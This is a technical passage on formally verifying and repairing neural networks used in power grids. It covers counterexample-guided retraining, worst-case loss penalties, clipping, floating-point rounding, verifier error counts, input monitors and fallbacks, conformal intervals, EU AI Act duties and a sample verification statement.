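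In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) measured how much the relaxation contributed to a network's poor error bound. Their network has 32 ReLUs and estimates the fuel injected into an engine from noisy sensor readings. After ordinary training, the relaxed bound on its worst-case relative error, averaged over 1,000 test inputs, was 50.09%. An exact solver, which took 15 to 20 minutes, gave 45.63%, and a gradient search reached 43.88%. The relaxation therefore added less than 5 percentage points, and the rest was a real weakness of the network.

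On larger networks, the exact check may not finish, so the cause of the failure stays unknown. For one 793-bus network, Giraud and colleagues proved only that no generator exceeds its active-power limits by more than 3,820 per unit. On the usual 100 MVA base, that is 29 times the grid's total nominal load. The worst violation in the test set was 0.75 per unit, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 3,820 per unit.

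An impossible witness indicates a missing constraint, as with the 9-bus wind farm that fed a grid without load. The engineer adds the constraint and verifies again. The next witness may also be impossible, so the engineer repeats this step until the limit holds or a realistic witness appears. A realistic witness does not prove that the neural network is wrong, because a simulation may confirm the extreme output. In that case, the prediction is right and the grid needs more reserve.

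### Adding witnesses to the training data

The most direct repair is to train the network on the inputs it gets wrong. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this in 2019 with their sparse 9-bus security classifier:

1. For each of the 8,500 training points, they solved for a nearby input with a different predicted label.
2. They computed the correct label of that input by conventional methods. If the label really does change there, the input has crossed the true security boundary and the network has made no mistake.
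3. They added the wrongly labelled inputs, 1,152 in all, to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained.

| Measure on the test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Points with a false label change within 1% of the input range | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Points with a false label change within 10% of the input range | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis took witnesses only from the training set, so the test set remained a fair check. Average accuracy and robustness both improved, probably because the witnesses lay near the security boundary, where the original data were too sparse. However, the new data set was 14% larger, and they did not retrain a second network on 1,152 ordinary points for comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from more data and more training.

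In *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) adapt the data set during training. They apply this to AC optimal power flow and report substantially better worst-case performance.

Retraining a regression network requires a correct target value for each witness. For optimal power flow, a solver can compute this value. A load forecaster's witness describes a day that never happened, so it has no recorded demand. The engineer can instead use loads from similar recorded days, or penalise any forecast at the witness that falls outside the acceptable range, which requires no target value.

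Removing one error can create another. The reference formula from the section on physical models gives a load of 100 MW at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the two-input example forecasts 110 MW. Suppose an engineer adds both witnesses to two hot-day records of 120 MW at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and retrains only the output layer. The only exact fit to these four points is

y = 80 + 20·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 20·ReLU(x1 − x2)

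At (0, 0), the new forecast is 80 MW, while the formula gives 100 MW. The worst-case error has doubled from 10 to 20 MW and is now an under-forecast, which is usually more dangerous than an over-forecast. Because the training error is zero, only a new verification or a test at the right input would reveal the problem.

Engineers therefore alternate between retraining and verification until the verifier finds no violation, a procedure called counterexample-guided repair. Each verification must search the whole input set again, because checking only the old witnesses would have passed the network above. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) investigates whether the loop must end after finitely many rounds. A project plan should cap the number of rounds rather than assume that the loop will end.

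### Training on a wider range than the certified one

Venzke and colleagues recommend training on a wider range than the one to be certified, because the worst cases of their networks lay at the edges of the training range. When they took networks trained on loads of 60% to 100% and checked them only on loads of 68% to 92%, the worst cases were smaller. This evidence is indirect, because they did not retrain any network on a wider range.

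Keeping the certified range at 60% to 100%, with margins in the same proportion, would require training data from about 47% to 113%. But above 100%, the optimal power-flow problem often has no solution for the network to learn. Forecasters have a similar difficulty, because they have no data for days hotter than the hottest on record. In such cases, the engineer can widen the training range on one side only, or certify a narrower range and use a conventional method outside it.

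Narrowing the input range also helps less when a network is hard to bound. Giraud and colleagues shrank the load range for networks that predict bus voltages, but the proved bounds on violations stayed large even on very small ranges. They attribute this to the relaxation of the AC equations, so the remedy in that case is a tighter bound.

### Pruning and smaller networks

Some networks fail only because the verifier runs out of time. Pruning, the sparsification described earlier, can let the verifier decide the same property in time. It leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged but often narrows the range of each pre-activation, so the verifier can prove more ReLUs stable.

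In the two-input example, setting both hidden weights on x2 to zero leaves y = 100 + 20·ReLU(x1). The pre-activations then range from −1 to 1 instead of −2 to 2, and the linear upper bound falls from 130 MW to the exact maximum of 120 MW. The forecast at (0, 1) also changes, from 110 to 100 MW. The new forecast happens to match the reference formula, but pruning does not guarantee this, so the engineer has to test the pruned network's accuracy as well as verify it.

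Simplifying the network in other ways can reduce accuracy more. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis reached 98.3% accuracy with three layers of 50 neurons but at most 90.7% with one layer of 150, although the exact program has 150 ReLUs in both cases. They cite evidence that a large pruned network can outperform a small dense one, which favours starting with a large network and pruning it.

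### Putting the worst case into the training loss

Ordinary training minimises a loss, usually the average squared error over the training data, and engineers can add a penalty for breaking grid limits. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that penalising generator-limit violations at the training points cut the verified worst-case violation by at least 25%. Penalties that grow faster than the violation reduce the worst case further. However, the penalty still covers only sampled inputs.

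Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, describe their procedure as the first to train for both good average performance and small worst-case violations. It solved mixed-integer programs during training, which Giraud and colleagues criticise as too slow for large networks. They replaced those programs with bounds from CROWN, in a method that they first published in October 2025 and later revised. One training round works as follows:

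1. Take the full range of loads, 60% to 100% of nominal, as the input set.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's outputs over this set.
3. Convert these into bounds on generator power, line currents and voltages.
4. Add the amounts by which these bounds exceed the grid's limits to the loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight.
5. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers the total loss.

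Step 3 needs approximations, because CROWN works with linear functions. A voltage with horizontal part a and vertical part b has the size √(a² + b²). Giraud and colleagues bound it from above by

max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414·min(|a|, |b|)

For a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the formula gives 1.05 instead of the true value of 1. Its result is never too low and at most about 8% too high. For products of voltage and current, they use the tightest linear bounds that the ranges of the two factors allow.

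They trained two designs. The power network predicts each generator's power and voltage, and a separate power-flow calculation fills in the rest of the grid. The verifier cannot analyze that calculation, so it can check only the generator predictions. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and all other quantities are computed from those voltages by formula. The table gives proved upper bounds on the voltage network's worst violations, with and without the new penalty.

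| Grid | Active power, per unit | Reactive power, per unit | Line current, as a multiple of the limit | Voltage, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

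The bound on violations is now much lower for every kind of limit in the table, but only the line currents on the 57-bus grid are proven to have no violations. For the power network, the generator voltages on the 118-bus grid are also proven to have no violations. The other bounds are still too high for an operator to rely on. For example, with a lower voltage limit of 0.94 per unit, a violation of 0.35 would mean a predicted voltage of 0.59.

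The bounds fell far more than the violations that testing could find. On the 118-bus grid, the worst active-power violation in the test set rose from 1.21 to 1.48 per unit, while the bound fell from 70.98 to 2.32. The true worst case lies somewhere between the test violation and the bound, so it may have fallen a great deal or even risen slightly. The penalty certainly made the network easier to bound, which is valuable in itself because an operator can plan for a violation of 2.32 per unit but not for one of 70.98.

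The penalty averages over all constraints, so a few large violations can remain after retraining. In the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator limits had proven violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while one generator's violation remained at 10.83%. A penalty on the largest violation would target that generator directly.

Training the voltage network took 12% longer on the 57-bus grid and 42% longer on the 793-bus grid (28.3 hours, up from 19.9). The power network took about as long to train as before. Giraud and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as limited, which is consistent with a change of at most 2 percentage points in their score for closeness to the optimal cost. Their power-balance scores for individual buses fell more on the 793-bus grid, from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power.

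### Average accuracy against the worst case

Loose bounds can make this kind of training too cautious. In the two-input example, a limit of 125 MW leads to a penalty because the bound is 130 MW, even though the true maximum of 120 MW is within the limit. If training can change only the two output weights and keeps them equal, it has to lower them from 10 to 8.33 to bring the bound down to 125 MW. This reduces the highest forecast from 120 MW to 116.7 MW and makes hot-day forecasts less accurate.

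The fuel-sensor network of Wong and colleagues shows the trade-off in a trained regression model. For each training input with true output y, they bounded the network's output between L and U over the sensor noise, and minimised

max( (L − y)², (U − y)² )

The allowed noise was 1% in one sensor's readings and 0.1% in the other's. The table gives the mean relative errors on the test set and the exact worst-case errors.

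| Training | No noise | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 8.76% | 45.63% |
| With random noise added to the data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 35.07% |
| On the bounds | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.51% |
| On the bounds for large fuel quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 35.55% |

Training on the bounds cut the worst case by almost two-thirds but raised the ordinary error by more than 4 percentage points. If sensor noise is random, the ordinary network is still more accurate. The network trained on the bounds is better when the engineer needs a guarantee or expects somebody to falsify the readings.

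The last row shows a compromise for a sensor whose accuracy matters most at large fuel quantities. In the top 40% of the output range, where the penalty applied, the worst-case error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%, while the ordinary error rose only from 2.7% to 3%. These figures are averages over test inputs, so the error for a single input can be higher. A utility could similarly restrict the penalty to peak hours, when a bad load forecast does the most harm.

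### Clipping and restoring the output

The cheapest way to enforce an acceptable range [a, b] is to clip the output, replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b. Two ReLUs do this exactly:

clipped output = a + ReLU(f(x) − a) − ReLU(f(x) − b)

Clipping the model's output keeps every forecast within a chosen range without retraining, but clipping alone does not bound the error. In the two-input example, clipping to between 100 and 120 MW leaves the wrong forecast of 110 MW at (0, 1) unchanged. If the true load always lies within the range, the error cannot exceed the range's width, here 20 MW. If a heatwave pushes the load to 150 MW, the clipped forecast is at least 30 MW too low, and clipping does not limit how large this error can become.

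Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clip predicted generator settings to their limits because operators control the generators. Line flows and voltages follow from physics, so clipping a predicted line flow doesn't prevent the line from overloading. Clipping generator settings can also upset the balance between supply and demand. If a neural network schedules 110 MW from one generator and 20 MW from another to meet a demand of 130 MW, but the first can produce only 100 MW, the clipped schedule is 10 MW short.

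Restoration corrects all the quantities together. In the October 2025 version of their work, Giraud and colleagues solved for the operating point that satisfies every AC constraint and has the smallest summed squared difference from the prediction. They compared this with a warm start, in which a conventional solver uses the network's prediction as the starting point in its search for the cheapest schedule. The table shows the results relative to solving the problem from scratch, for voltage networks trained without the worst-case penalty.

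| Grid | Restoration: cost | Restoration: time | Warm start: cost | Warm start: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | +0.6% | −22.2% | 0.0% | −38.9% |
| 118 buses | +4.0% | +9.4% | 0.0% | +3.0% |
| 300 buses | +9.1% | −21.6% | −0.8% | −6.4% |
| 793 buses | +84% | −7.5% | 0.0% | −3.0% |

The cost on the 300-bus grid is negative because the warm-started runs used relaxed constraints at the slack bus. Restoration was expensive on the largest grid because the nearest permitted schedule may not be cheap, and this network had not fully converged in training. With the worst-case penalty, the extra cost there fell from 84% to 41%. Both corrections lose nearly all of the network's speed advantage. If most predictions need correcting, the warm start is usually the better choice because it takes about as long as restoration and also finds the cheapest schedule. The revised version of the work no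 longer includes restoration.

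## What a certificate covers in operation

A certificate is a proved statement about one network over one input set. In daily service, the operator relies on a larger program that reads live data, scales it, runs the network and passes a number to the dispatcher. The proof covers that number only if the program uses the verified weights and preprocessing, the inputs lie in the verified set, the arithmetic matches the verifier's model of it, and the verifier has no bug that affects the result.

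### The same weights and the same scaling

The engineer can check that the installed weights match the verified ones by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files. A pruned network needs its own proof, and so does one compressed to fit a small device, for example by rounding each weight to 8 bits.

Mistakes in preprocessing are harder to notice. The two-input example divides the temperature's difference from normal by 10 to obtain x1. Suppose a software update changes the divisor to 8. On a day 10 °C above normal, x1 becomes 1.25, and with a normal recent load the forecast is 125 MW, although the proved maximum is 120 MW. The weights have not changed and the proof is still correct, but x1 = 1 now means 8 °C above normal. Because scaling is linear, the engineer can merge it into the first layer before verification. The verifier then works in degrees and megawatts, and the proof covers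 the scaling too.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers usually run it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The computed output therefore depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

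*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a bound can be correct for the real-valued network but fail for the deployed one. The order of additions, which affects rounding, can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on some systems it varies between runs. If the order is fixed and known, interval propagation that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules gives bounds that hold for the deployed network. Fixed-point arithmetic, which some small controllers use, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit.

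Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286.

Errors of this size rarely matter to a forecast. In the two-input example, 32-bit rounding changes the output by less than 0.0001 MW, or 100 watts. Manino and colleagues also translated networks from the yearly verification competition into C code and replayed the known violations, which recurred for 206 of 208 properties. This suggests that rounding rarely changes whether a property holds, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns violations, not proofs. An engineer can allow for rounding error by proving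 a slightly stricter limit than the grid needs, such as 124.9 MW instead of 125 MW. The margin has to exceed the error, which is easy to bound for two ReLUs but much harder for a deep network.

The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. They solved 42% of single-layer cases but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC solved the most cases, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without a wrong answer. Only PeSCo reported unsafe code as safe, in 10 cases. These tools may help to check one layer of a controller, but they cannot yet verify a typical forecaster.

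### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

The verification competition publicly records verifier errors. The table combines the 2025 counts from Kaulen and colleagues with the 2026 counts from Ladner and colleagues for the seven tools ranked in both years.

| Tool | Wrong in 2025, exact check | Wrong in 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
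| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The highest count in 2026 was 955, from Agate, a newcomer that its developer describes as unfinished.

The two columns for 2025 differ only in how the organisers checked witnesses. The same witness sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers repeated the scoring and accepted witnesses that came within a millionth of a violation. This changed 433 "proved" verdicts from correct to wrong. A proof with almost no margin therefore gives weak protection, even when a good tool produced it.

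The counts include "violated" verdicts without a valid witness, which waste an engineer's time. A false "proved" is more dangerous because it creates false confidence, and the competition can miss it. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a witness. The correct verdicts are known for one benchmark, because its designer generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, and encoded each as a ReLU network. A user can make a similar check on a small scale by running a new installation on the two-input example, which should give exactly 100 and 120 MW.

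A better safeguard is a proof that a second program can check. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier Marabou can record one. The proof is a tree that branches wherever the solver split a ReLU. Each branch ends with multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

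The last case in the earlier proof for 125 MW, with both ReLUs on, shows what such a record contains. A violation would require 10·h1 + 10·h2 ≥ 25. Multiplying h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 by 10 and adding them gives 10·h1 + 10·h2 = 20·x1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 20 gives 20·x1 ≤ 20. Together these imply 25 ≤ 20, which is false. The checker only has to multiply and add, so it can be far simpler than the solver that found the multipliers.

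In 2024, Marabou could produce proofs with only some of its features, and not with parallel solving. A formally verified proof checker was still in development. The competition's organisers name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof protects only against bugs in the verifier, not against rounding in the deployed program, because it applies to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic.

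### What can go wrong while the proof holds

A certificate bounds the forecast but not the actual load. If a new factory adds 15 MW to demand, the errors in the two-input example shift by 15 MW, yet the output range is still 100 to 120 MW. The network also cannot respond to anything missing from its inputs. It has no calendar input, so it gives the same forecast for a holiday and a working day with the same temperature and recent load.

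| Change in service | Does the proved range still hold? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Customers install heat pumps and demand rises | Yes, but forecasts become too low | Track recent errors, then retrain and verify again |
| A holiday that the inputs do not show | Yes, but the forecast may be wrong | Add the feature, or let the operator correct the forecast |
| A faulty sensor reports a plausible value | Yes, but the forecast may be wrong | Compare the reading with a second source |
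| A fault or extreme weather moves an input outside the set | No | Input-range monitor and fallback forecast |
| New weights, scaling or software | Not until someone checks it | Verify again before release |

The proof also doesn't show how likely each output is. When recent load is normal, the two-input example forecasts more than 115 MW if the temperature is over 7.5 °C above normal. If daily departures from normal follow a bell curve, this happens on about 24 days a year with a standard deviation of 5 °C and about two with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The output range is the same in both climates, so a planner who wants to weigh the cost of reserves against the risk also needs weather records.

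### Monitor, fallback and re-verification

An input-range monitor compares every input with the verified limits before the network runs. It must also test any other constraint that the proof used, such as a ramp limit or a power balance. Many programs store a missing reading as "not a number", and comparing that value with any limit returns false. The monitor should therefore accept x1 only when it lies between −1 and 1, because a rule that rejects x1 when it is above 1 or below −1 would let the missing reading through.

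When the monitor rejects an input, the program needs another forecast. One option is to move the input back to the nearest limit. On a day 15 °C above normal, x1 is 1.5 and the two-input example forecasts 130 MW. Replacing 1.5 with 1 lowers the forecast to 120 MW, inside the proved range, but this is a forecast for a cooler day. Using it would leave the operator short of power if demand keeps rising with temperature.

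A separate fallback is usually safer, as long as it does not use the failed input. Last week's load at the same hour is a reasonable substitute when a temperature sensor breaks, but a poor one at the start of a heatwave, when a simple weather-based formula and an operator's judgement should do better. The fallback will often run in extreme weather. If the input set covers 99.9% of hours, the fallback runs for about nine hours a year, and many of these may be the hours of highest demand.

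A utility that retrains its model every month also has to verify it every month. If the verification does not finish in time, the utility can keep the old model in service, since its certificate is still valid. But the certificate does not show that the old model is still accurate, so the utility should compare the recent errors of both models before deciding.

### Intervals for the actual load

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, one about the actual outcome. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, set out the standard method. The engineer sets aside N past cases that the network did not see in training, computes the error |Y − f(X)| for each, and takes the quantile of these errors at the level

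(1 − α)·(1 + 1/N)

Here α is the accepted share of misses, and q is the resulting error. The interval f(x) ± q contains the actual outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the engineer has data from 99 past days and accepts misses 10% of the time. The formula selects the 90th smallest error, say 6 MW, so a forecast of 110 MW becomes an interval from 104 to 116 MW. If the new day is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

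| | Verified output range | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The forecast | The actual load |
| Coverage | Every input in the set | At least a stated share of cases |
| Main assumption | The running model matches the verified one | Past and new cases are exchangeable |
| Data needed | None beyond the trained network | Past cases with recorded outcomes |

The stated coverage is an average over all days. If the interval covers 94% of mild days and 54% of hot days, and one day in ten is hot, it still covers 90% overall. The engineer can calibrate hot days separately if there are enough of them. A 99% interval requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a 99.9% interval requires at least 999, or almost three years of daily data. Conformal prediction is therefore poorly suited to very rare events.

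#### Why time series are difficult

Electricity data are not exchangeable, since some orderings are more likely than others. Demand has seasons and trends, and a forecast that was too low yesterday is often too low again today. An interval calibrated in spring may be too narrow in August. Even if the interval misses demand on only 10% of days over a year, most of those 36 days could fall in one hot summer, when the reserve is already under strain.

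Calibrating on recent weeks helps the interval follow the season, but the original proof no longer applies. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the interval after each outcome. It replaces α with a working value α(t) and updates it by

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the load fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α(t) and widens the next interval, while a success narrows it slightly. These steps balance only when the share of misses is close to α, so the long-run average comes out right even when demand changes. The method still makes no promise about any particular day.

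#### Using both guarantees

A verified bound can extend a conformal interval to cover faulty inputs. Suppose the engineer calibrated the 6 MW interval with correct inputs, but the temperature and recent load may now be wrong by up to 2 °C and 2 MW. Anywhere in the verified set, such errors change the forecast of the two-input example by at most 4 MW. If the data are exchangeable, the actual load therefore lies within 6 + 4 = 10 MW of the forecast with at least 90% probability. The 4 MW bound holds for every input error within these limits, including deliberate ones.

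The engineer must not cut the interval off at the verified maximum of 120 MW, because the actual load can exceed the highest possible forecast. A forecast of 118 MW therefore keeps its full interval, from 112 to 124 MW.

Ovalle and colleagues combine the two ideas differently, for networks inside an optimiser. They encode the network in a mixed-integer program and require the whole conformal interval, not just the prediction, to lie within the acceptable range. A second model widens the interval where errors tend to be larger. Their 1 − α guarantee assumes that, among truly acceptable options, meeting the interval requirement does not change how often the interval contains the true value. This is a strong assumption because, as they point out, optimisers tend to select points where the model is wrong. An engineer should test the chosen schedules separately before relying on the stated probability.

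### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. Its list of high-risk uses in Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the supply of electricity, but not every AI system that a utility uses. Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*, conclude from a late draft that most AI systems related to the power system can be considered high-risk. That reading is broader than the adopted wording.

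Whether a forecaster is a safety component depends on its use. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A day-ahead load forecast used to buy power does not fit this description. A neural network that disconnects a line when it estimates a dangerous voltage probably does. Forecasts used to set emergency reserves are a less clear case, because the definition in Article 3 also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, so a provider of such a forecaster should check them and the current text of the Act.

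For high-risk systems, Pelekis and colleagues list duties on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not require a formal proof, but a verification report can support the documentation and the case for robustness, and the monitor's log can form part of the records. Under Article 15, backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness, and a fallback forecast serves as one.

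These duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

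### A model verification statement

A verification statement should show an operator, on one page, what the proof covers and what to do when it does not apply. The one below is for the two-input example. The network, the 125 MW limit and the 6 MW interval are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Load forecaster, version 1: y = 100 + 10·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 10·ReLU(x1 − x2), in MW. The release record holds the file's fingerprint. |
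| Scaling | x1 = (temperature − normal temperature) / 10 °C. x2 = (recent load − 100 MW) / 20 MW. |
| Verified input set | Temperature from 10 °C below to 10 °C above normal, with recent load from 80 to 120 MW, in any combination. |
| Requirement | The forecast never exceeds 125 MW. |
| Result | Proved. Every forecast in the set lies between 100 and 120 MW. |
| Witnesses | 120 MW at 10 °C above normal, for any recent load in the set. 100 MW at 5 °C below normal with a recent load of 104 MW. |
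| Input errors | Errors of up to 2 °C and 2 MW change the forecast by at most 4 MW, if the true and the reported inputs both lie in the set. |
| Method | Exact, by splitting on both ReLUs. A reader can check each case by hand. |
| Arithmetic | The proof uses real numbers. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a forecast by less than 0.0001 MW. |
| Comparison with the reference formula | The forecast is never below the formula's value and at most 10 MW above it. |
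| Actual load | Outside the proof. A separate 90% conformal interval is the forecast ± 6 MW, from 99 past days with correct inputs. It assumes exchangeable days. |
| Also outside the proof | Changes in demand after training, holidays, the probability of an extreme forecast, and the safety of any controller that uses the forecast. |
| Monitor | Accept an input only if both values are present and inside the verified set. Log every rejection. |
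| Fallback | If the temperature is missing, use last week's load for the same hour. In extreme weather, use the weather-based formula and alert the operator. |
| Valid until | Any change to the weights, scaling, input set, software or hardware. Verify again before the changed system enters service. |
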